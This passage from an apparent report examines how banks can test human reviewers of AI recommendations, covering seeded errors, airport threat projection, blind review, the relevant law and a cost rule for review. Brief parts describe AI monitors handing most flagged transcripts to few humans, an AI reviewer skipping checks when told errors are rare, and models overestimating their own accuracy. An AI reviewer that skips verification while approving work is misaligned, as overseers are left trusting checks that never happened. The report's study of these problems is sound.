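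Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, largely avoided this problem. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough to barely raise the proportion of mammograms with cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 cases together. A bank that wants a realistic figure should spread out its seeded errors in the same way, which will take most of a year.

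If the bank seeds errors permanently, reviewers always work with the higher error rate, so the measurement is less misleading. It is doubtful that this also makes them better reviewers. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) inserted extra cases with tumours into two laboratory screening experiments and compared this with having two people read each image. Participants in the first experiment shifted their threshold for reporting a tumour, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. The bank should therefore check whether any rise in detection comes with a rise in false alarms.

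AI reviewers can have the same problem as people. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that could look up figures before approving another model's draft. When the prompt said that 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, the reviewing model checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A security officer who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system inserted the threat. If it did, the officer examines the bag again with the inserted picture removed.

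*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of finding the real item were nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in projection score.

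The projection score is therefore a reasonable way to compare officers, but it exaggerates how many real threats they find. Officers found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones, which may be easier to spot because they often look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers rated about a third of a sample of projections as unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because officers had improved or had begun to recognise the pictures. The system kept no usable record of false alarms, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100 per cent.

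Scores for individuals need a lot of data. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers, as opposed to luck. It reached 0.7 after roughly 100 images per officer. If a test with reliability $r_1$ becomes $k$ times as long, its new reliability is

$$r_2=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

so 200 images would give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. An analyst who reviews 20 files a day sees about 2,500 in half a year, and at this airport's target rate of 2.9 per cent, about 70 of them would be seeded. The airport's numbers won't transfer exactly to company files, but they suggest that a bank should judge the team long before it judges any one analyst.

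A bank's closest equivalent to a covert test is a fictitious application submitted like any other. It tests the AI and the reviewer together, whereas a seeded error tests only the reviewer.

### Blind second review

Seeded errors test only for mistakes somebody at the bank has thought of. To look for others, the bank can draw a random sample of cleared files and have a second person review each one from the original documents. The review is blind if that person sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. It works best if the sampled files arrive in the ordinary queue, so nobody treats them differently.

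The difficulty is that errors are so rare. Suppose the bank checks 1,500 cleared files and finds nothing wrong. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1500}=0.05$$

which gives $p$ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of files.) In a year with 9,330 cleared files, that rate would mean 18 or 19 wrong clearances. The running example has 20. After 75 working days of review at 20 files a day, a bank with a perfect result could not rule out having nearly as many bad customers as before.

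A typical sample of this size would contain about three of the wrong files. Finding three would put the error rate between 0.04 and 0.58 per cent, or between 4 and 54 wrong files a year, which is hardly more helpful. Both calculations assume that the second reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 70 per cent, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 0.2 to almost 0.3 per cent.

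Sampling risky files more heavily finds more errors for the same amount of reading, and the EDPS recommends it. The rule from the previous section picks out 1,000 cleared files with warning signs, 12 of which are wrong. A random sample of 250 of these would contain about three wrong files, as many as a random sample of 1,500 from all the cleared files. Because the bank has read a quarter of the group, each error it finds represents about four in the group. The bank still has to sample the other 8,330 files to learn about the errors that the rule misses.

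Blind review comes too late to prevent harm, but it is the only one of these tests that can reveal a kind of mistake nobody had imagined. For that purpose, finding one such mistake may be more useful than measuring the error rate precisely.

### The AI alone, the person alone, and both

Reviewers might catch 70 per cent of the AI's errors and still make decisions worse, if they also override many correct recommendations. The bank therefore has to compare the results of the AI alone, a person alone and a person with the AI.

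*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) explains how to do this with real cases. In each case, a random draw determines whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. The cases without it show how well people decide alone, the cases with it show how well they decide with the AI, and the recommendations themselves show how well the AI would do alone. In the paper's data, replacing a human judge with a risk score or a language model led to worse classifications. In the bail study described earlier, by contrast, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A bank can't assume that either result applies to its own analysts.

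The comparison is simpler with closed files, because the bank knows the right answers. Suppose it prepares 200 files on bad companies and 200 on sound ones. Two analysts review each file, and one of them, chosen at random, sees the AI's recommendation. The results might look like this.

| Who decides | Bad companies cleared, of 200 | Sound companies stopped, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 10 |
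| Person alone | 40 | 10 |
| Person with AI | 32 | 4 |

People did better with the AI than without it, but the combination cleared 12 more bad companies than the AI did alone. A bank that left out the first row would miss this. The bank checks the files one by one and finds that the analysts stopped 4 of the 20 bad companies that the AI had missed, but released 16 that it had correctly flagged. If the analysts were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time.

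The analysts did help the sound companies, releasing 8 of the 10 that the AI had wrongly flagged and stopping only 2 others. Whether the combination is better overall depends on how much worse it is to clear a bad company than to stop a sound one. If analysts could stop companies but not release flagged ones, 16 bad companies would get through and 12 sound ones would be stopped.

Since half of these files are bad, the test is better for comparing the three arrangements than for predicting how many errors will get through in practice. The result also applies only to this model, these analysts and this screen. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly proposes reporting reliability for a specific combination of people and AI, along with how much supervision that combination needs.

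### Acting on the results

The bank should decide before the test what result it would find unacceptable, because people can rationalize almost any figure afterwards. The right response depends on where the reviewers fail, so it helps to test them on some of the same kinds of error without AI output and at different times of day.

| Result | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Some reviewers miss errors, with or without the AI, that colleagues find | Skill | Retrain them on real examples |
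| Reviewers find errors alone but miss them after seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Change the screen so that they decide first |
| Reviewers find errors in a short queue but miss them in a long one | Workload | Reduce the volume |
| Nobody finds a type of error, even with training and time | The evidence isn't in front of them | Provide it, or stop relying on review for that error |
| The person with the AI does no better than the AI alone | Review adds nothing | Stop counting the sign-off as a safeguard |
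| Reviewers often override the AI and are usually right | A poor AI | Repair or withdraw it |

Workload can affect performance quickly. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes an airport study in which detection of projected threats fell after only ten minutes when officers were busy. On the last row, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until it is fixed.

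After any of these changes, the bank has to test again with new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones. If reviewers catch almost none of the missing owners, the bank is already operating without that control. Even so, ceasing to rely on the review can be the hardest of the responses, because the sign-off looks reassuring on an organisation chart and removing it looks like a loss of control.

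### Who runs such tests

Regulators have begun to recommend these methods. The EDPS checklist, published in May 2026, includes regularly inserting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, periodically testing staff without the system, and auditing a set share of decisions, for example 10 per cent. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log overrides with reasons and to set sample sizes and error tolerances. It also suggests the option of "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information.

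*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a minimum reporting standard for companies that let AI agents do much of their research. The standard would cover how much of the review of agents' work a company has handed to other agents. At Anthropic, for example, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them. Companies now disclose such figures voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures.

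Few results from tests of reviewers have been published. Aviation has the best data, but its large study covers only one airport. Banks do not appear to publish how many seeded errors their reviewers miss. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a money launderer could exploit the knowledge that missing owners get through two times out of three, but that does not justify withholding the figures from a supervisor or an external auditor.

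## What law and regulators require of records and reviewers

Few laws require an organisation to test its reviewers. Most rules concern who takes part in a decision, what that person can do and which records the organisation keeps. The best-known rules protect individuals, so several of them do not apply when a bank checks companies.

### When must a person take part?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest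 the decision.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work with a supplier. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. When the applicant asked for information, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA would deny having decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

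The Court did not say what share of decisions must follow the score. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to refusal. A company that sells banks a news-based risk score for individuals could be in the same position as SCHUFA if the banks turn away nearly everyone with a bad score.

Article 22 does not protect companies, although a sole trader could rely on it. For the trading company in the running example, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation matters more because it covers customers of every kind. From July 2027, its Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automated processes to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely it checks one. The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. On a plain reading, a person has to take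 part in all 10,000 of the bank's decisions each year, including those on the 9,330 files that the AI clears, where reviewers have the most trouble finding errors.

The United Kingdom relaxed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR now let organisations automate most significant decisions, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The data protection regulator, the ICO, called this a change to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Stricter limits remain for special category data, such as health, ethnicity and political opinions. A search for politically exposed persons may reveal which party someone belongs to, so these limits may apply to a British bank's customer checks.

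Police and other law-enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. These rules cover only decisions with adverse effects, whereas under the UK GDPR an automatic approval can also count as a significant decision. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement.

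California's privacy regulations apply to automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. From 1 January 2027, a business that makes such decisions without human involvement must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. The underlying statute exempts data covered by federal financial-privacy law, so much of retail banking is excluded. In September 2026 California also enacted a law against firing workers on an AI system's decision alone. This law may matter to a bank that uses software to score its analysts.

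| Rule | Whom it protects | Must a person take part before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals | Yes, unless a contract, a law or consent permits automation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Individuals | Usually not, but the person can request human intervention afterwards |
| California's privacy regulations | Individuals | No, but automation brings a duty to notify and usually to offer an opt-out |
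| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, from July 2027 | All customers, including companies | Yes |

### What counts as taking part?

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the most detailed official account of what human review should involve. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision while they can still influence it, have the authority to change it, and take into account the data behind it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

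The reviewer has to do this for every decision. According to the draft, occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. A blind second review of 10 per cent of files can show how well a process works, but it leaves the other 90 per cent just as automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because the designer can't influence a particular person's result. In the draft's example, an attendance system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and the decision has meaningful human involvement if a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

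California's regulations similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes an earlier ICO statement that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. This test is sensible because frequent agreement alone does not show that a review was meaningless. A provisional decision recorded by the reviewer before seeing the AI's recommendation would be good evidence of a genuine assessment.

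Organisations often overestimate how much their staff contribute to AI-assisted decisions. Inside Privacy describes an ICO report on recruitment that drew on more than 30 employers. Many said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that people often had no meaningful involvement.

Whether the UK's rules on automated decisions apply to an AI application with some human involvement depends on how meaningful that involvement is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites Bank of England figures from 2024 on financial firms. Three-quarters of UK financial firms used AI, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. Most of the others therefore had some human involvement, though the figures don't show how meaningful it was.

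The draft also has a potentially large gap for fixed rules. A system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a "decision" in the ICO's sense. This is reasonable for payment cards, but someone could describe Robodebt's averaging formula similarly, since officials chose the formula and the software only did the division. The better argument is that Robodebt did make decisions, because it evaluated people's income records and determined that they owed money. The ICO should say so in the final version.

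The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, but *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the guidance as a draft. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow. The government can also define by regulation which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

### What must the reviewer be able to do?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or select job applicants. The Act's list of high-risk systems does not include ordinary due diligence on companies, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank may therefore have to comply with Article 14 in its loan department but not in the team that checks company customers.

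Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table shows how the article's five requirements apply to a bank that uses AI to assess personal loans.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The loan officer knows that the score is unreliable for people who recently moved to the country |
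| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that people tend to follow the score too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether 0.8 is a probability of repayment or of default |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The officer can approve a loan that the system recommends refusing |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The officer can stop further automatic refusals after discovering a fault |

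This list of abilities does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that someone monitors and can stop may comply. The abilities must also be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and doing so is useful here because a provider then can't assume that any person in front of a screen is a safeguard. But being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one despite a warning. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, which an officer with four minutes per file arguably lacks.

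The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to the explanatory recitals that precede the Act's articles. EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply when a bank compares a new customer's selfie with their passport, because this only confirms that the person is who they claim to be.

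None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

American bank supervisors have considered the same abilities but have not made them mandatory. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that for higher-risk uses examiners may consider whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework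 distinguishes approval before an action takes effect from active monitoring by someone who can step in. The right level of oversight depends partly on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes.

### What must the organisation record?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act does not specify the exact contents of the logs for most systems. For remote biometric identification, they must include at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match.

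Financial rules are usually more specific about documents and longer in duration. They apply however the bank reached its decision.

| Rule | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatically generated logs of high-risk systems | At least six months. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial law requires |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, from July 2027 | Documents and information from customer checks | Five years after the relationship ends or the bank refuses the customer |
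| US customer identification rule | The customer's identifying information | Five years after the account closes |
| US customer identification rule | How the bank verified identity and resolved any substantive discrepancy | Five years after making the record |
| US sanctions regulations | A full and accurate record of each transaction they cover | Ten years |

The rule on discrepancies suits AI-assisted checks well. If the model reads one date of birth from a passport and the application form gives another, the bank has to record how it resolved the difference rather than just overwrite the field. These minimum records fall well short of what an auditor needs to replay a case, because a bank could keep the passport and the final decision for five years without storing the prompt or the model's version.

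The OCC's nonbinding framework comes closer to recommending replay. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the practices banks should consider.

### Does any rule require identical outputs?

The rules described here require organisations to keep records, explain decisions and control errors, all of which are possible with a model whose answers vary. None of them requires a model to give the same output every time, although some technical papers claim that regulators require this.

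The provision in the AI Act that comes closest to requiring determinism is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects". A system that makes errors on 2 per cent of cases every month could meet this standard even if the errors fall on different cases each time. Always giving the same answer to the same input would not guarantee compliance, because the system could still become less accurate as its customers change.

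Words such as "re-create" may have added to the confusion between recovering a record and running the model again. American securities rules let brokers store records electronically if the audit trail allows them to re-create an original record that someone has changed or deleted. Here, "re-create" means to recover the stored document. Running the model again might produce a different one.

The long retention periods also make it unlikely that the law imposes a general duty to rerun decisions. A bank may have to keep customer records for ten years or more if the account stays open, while the supplier of a hosted model may withdraw the model after one year. If the law required an exact rerun, banks could hardly use hosted models for customer checks.

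Repeatability makes it easier to meet the duty to explain decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An organisation can test this by changing one fact and rerunning the case, which takes far fewer runs if the process is deterministic.

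American lenders must also give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework rates risk partly by whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for notices of refusal. If a model cites low income in one run and a short credit history in the next, the lender must give the reasons behind the decision it actually made, so a stored trace is more useful than a new run.

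The OCC's framework accounts for some variation in outputs. Morrison Foerster lists non-determinism among the factors that may affect how often and how thoroughly a bank tests a system. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or the supplier changes the model.

### How do US supervisors treat bank models?

From 2011 to 2026, American banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validation, which means checking that a model's design is sound and comparing its results with what later happened.

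The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) does not cover every system that affects decisions. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules and software whose design and use aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

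Deterministic rules therefore fall outside the definition only if they are not based on such a theory. The guidance still covers a statistical model that has been made repeatable. The table applies the definition to five possible steps in a company check. The answers marked "probably" are an interpretation, since the agencies have not ruled on these cases.

| Step | Does the guidance cover it? | Reason |
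|---|---|---|
| A statistical model estimates the probability of money laundering | Yes | It applies statistical theory to produce an estimate |
| A language model reads the share register | No | It is generative AI |
| Code adds up the blocked owners' stakes under the 50 Percent Rule | No | It applies arithmetic and a fixed legal rule |
| A fixed points table uses weights from a statistical analysis | Probably | Statistical theory underlies its design |
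| A program written by a language model applies the bank's written policy | Probably not | The finished program only follows fixed rules |

The definition gives banks an incentive to replace statistical models with written rules. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), simple rule-based systems may drop out of banks' model inventories. A bank might replace a statistical risk score with a rule that flags every company without revenue after three years. The rule is easier to explain and needs no validation under the guidance. It may also be less accurate, and without validation the bank is more likely to miss that it wrongly flags wind-farm developers.

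Simple calculations can still be unsafe. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, and Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud using fixed logic trees. Neither was a bank model, but similar methods in a bank could fall outside the guidance's definition. Banks could also take a system outside the guidance by replacing its statistical model with a language model, which is usually harder to validate. The guidance would have been better if it had defined its scope by the harm a wrong result can do.

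Several things weaken a bank's incentive to keep a system outside the guidance's scope. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, so keeping a system within its scope is less of a burden than before. Orrick notes that they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, also requires independent testing of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, whether it relies on rules or models.

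The agencies removed some useful advice along with the burdens. SR 11-7 explained how to analyse overrides, and warned that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means the model needs revision. According to Orrick, the new guidance no longer discusses override analysis in detail. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models without replacing it. Those models now come under the general guidance if they meet its new definition of a model.

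### What have supervisors done about newer AI?

When the agencies issued the April guidance, they promised a request for information (a formal call for comments) on how banks use AI. The request was still planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and Steptoe's November account of recent regulatory steps does not mention it. The FDIC has published a request that refers to AI agents, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

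Regulators' guidance on model risk left out newer AI, but bank examiners have still asked about it. CNA reports that they were asking banks how they used AI in know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening. By October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions and whether people remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, had argued that banks would need answers to such questions despite the omission.

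The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It creates no new duties, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

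The framework corrects the main weakness of the April definition by basing risk on consequences, autonomy and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers. Legal 500 reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier lower. That distinction is reasonable if the underwriter makes the decision, but if the underwriter only approves the AI's output, the bank gets a lower risk rating without any reduction in risk.

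State supervisors issued their own framework for examining AI in September 2026, according to Steptoe. Canada has chosen a broader definition of a model. In July, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The deadline is probably 1 May 2027, when Guideline E-23 from Canada's federal financial supervisor takes effect. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

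Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has directly addressed the incentive to avoid model controls by using rules instead. Under its model risk principles, in force since May 2024, firms should consider applying the relevant controls to complex deterministic methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods don't count as models. A British bank that replaces a statistical score with a complicated set of rules would therefore still have to consider whether the rules need validation.

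## Which cases need a sign-off, and what it costs

EU law will soon require a person to take part in every automated decision in banks' customer checks. Under such a rule, a bank can choose only how thoroughly to review each file. Without one, it can also choose which files to review. In both cases, the more time reviewers spend confirming correct recommendations, the less they have for wrong ones.

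### The decision rule

A review is worth doing if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its likely cost:

$$p \times q \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times M$$

On the left, $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it. On the right, $c$ is the cost of the review, $f$ is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct recommendation, and $M$ is the resulting loss. All these terms matter equally, though supporters of a sign-off tend to talk about $L$ and opponents about $c$. For example, if reviewers catch almost no wrong recommendations, the review isn't worth doing, however large $L$ is.

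A bank can estimate $q$ and $f$ with seeded errors and $p$ with a blind second review. $L$ is harder to estimate, because most wrong clearances probably cost the bank little and a few cost a great deal. If one wrong clearance in 50 led to a loss of $2.5 million and the rest cost nothing, the average would be $50,000. A bank that counts only its own losses will review too few cases, since much of the harm from money laundering falls on other people. The rule uses the average loss, so a small bank that could not survive the largest loss should review more cases than the rule suggests.

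### Working the rule on 9,330 files

In the running example, the AI clears 9,330 company files a year and 20 of those clearances are wrong. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file and catches 8 of the 20. The work takes 3,110 hours, or 389 hours for each error caught. At $60 an hour, each error caught costs about $23,000.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct clearances, they add 93 mistakes. At $500 each, the break-even loss rises to about $29,000. The rule gives the same figure:

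$$L > \frac{20 + 0.998 \times 0.01 \times 500}{\frac{20}{9330} \times 0.4} \approx 29{,}000$$

This review makes the decisions less accurate because it corrects 8 errors and introduces 93. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases reviewed. The AI is right on 99.8 per cent of the files it clears, which few people could match. Reviewing all of these files makes sense only if wrongly clearing one is at least 58 times as harmful as wrongly stopping a customer.

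A bank can instead have people spend an hour on each of 1,000 files chosen by a risk score. The table compares this with reviewing everything, on the assumption that the longer reviews catch 10 out of 14 errors and that reviewers wrongly overturn 1 per cent of correct clearances in every plan.

| Plan | Errors in the files | Errors caught | Review cost per error caught | Including wrongly stopped customers |
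|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,330 files, 20 minutes each | 20 | 8 | $23,000 | $29,000 |
| 1,000 files from a good risk score, one hour each | 14 | 10 | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| 1,000 files from a poor risk score, one hour each | 3 | About 2 | $28,000 | $30,000 |
| The 8,330 files that the good score left out, 20 minutes each | 6 | 2 or 3 | $69,000 | $87,000 |

With the good score, the bank catches more errors than if people read every file, in a third of the time. With the poor score, the plan fails because each error takes slightly longer to catch than if people read everything, and 17 wrong files go unread. A random 1,000 files would contain about two errors, so a score that finds three is hardly better than chance. The bank has to check a sample of the files the score left out to find out which kind of score it has.

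The last row matters to a bank that already reviews the riskiest files and is considering a sign-off on all the others. If a wrong clearance costs $50,000 on average, reviewing every file is better than reviewing none, because it costs $29,000 per error caught. But reviewing the second batch of 8,330 files still isn't worthwhile, because it costs $87,000 per error caught. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if a bank reviews files in order of expected saving, each further review saves no more than the one before it.

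The rule gives a different result for the 670 files that the AI flags, because 490 of those flags are wrong. Suppose a one-hour review recognises 80 per cent of the false alarms but wrongly releases 5 per cent of the truly bad companies, and each mistaken release costs $30,000. The expected cost per flagged file is then $60 for the reviewer's time and about $400 for mistaken releases. The review is worthwhile if wrongly refusing a sound company costs more than about $800, including the harm to the company, as a final refusal probably does.

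### Choosing by uncertainty

The idea of passing on only the doubtful cases is older than modern AI. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the best system declines when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of declining. This is the decision rule with a perfect reviewer, so that $q$ is 1 and $f$ is 0:

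$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

The threshold for review depends on which mistake the system might be making. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assign illustrative costs of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. At those costs, a person should check a prediction of "safe" if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance exceeds 33 per cent. A bank similarly needs a much lower threshold for clearances than for refusals.

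Reviewers make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others. Later work on "learning to defer" therefore trains a system to pass cases to an expert with particular strengths. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) criticises an earlier method because its model could not adapt to the expert it worked with. In a bank, a file about ship ownership should go to the analyst who knows shipping. Even a very uncertain file may not be worth reviewing. If reviewers catch only a third of missing owners, giving them more such files helps less than giving them better ownership records.

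Yu and colleagues found that Chow's simple rule cost less than an elaborate risk score on 1,208 days of river data. The score combined six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data, and was slightly better at ranking days by their risk of error. But it sent 44 per cent of days to a person and cost 0.567 units a day, while Chow's rule sent 31 per cent and cost 0.416. One likely reason is that 1,195 examples were too few to estimate error risks of about 1 per cent accurately.

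An older hand-made rule sent 93 per cent of the model's errors to human reviewers, but it also sent them three-quarters of all days. It cost 1.244 units a day, twice as much as a well-tuned system with no review. A supplier that advertises the share of errors its product passes to reviewers should therefore also have to state the share of all files it passes to them.

### Why a model's confidence can mislead

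Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence, the obvious measure of uncertainty, is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Letting language models choose for themselves when to ask a person adds another problem, because they differ greatly in how readily they ask.

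*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and worked out the accuracy at which each model would pass on half of its cases. This was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and above 90 per cent for several others, and a model's size did not predict it. If a bank replaces its model, its review queue could therefore double or almost vanish, even though nobody changed the policy.

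The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A model's average estimate can be nearly right even when its estimates in individual conditions are far off. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent, and its true accuracy was 78 per cent, but the estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high in one moderation condition.

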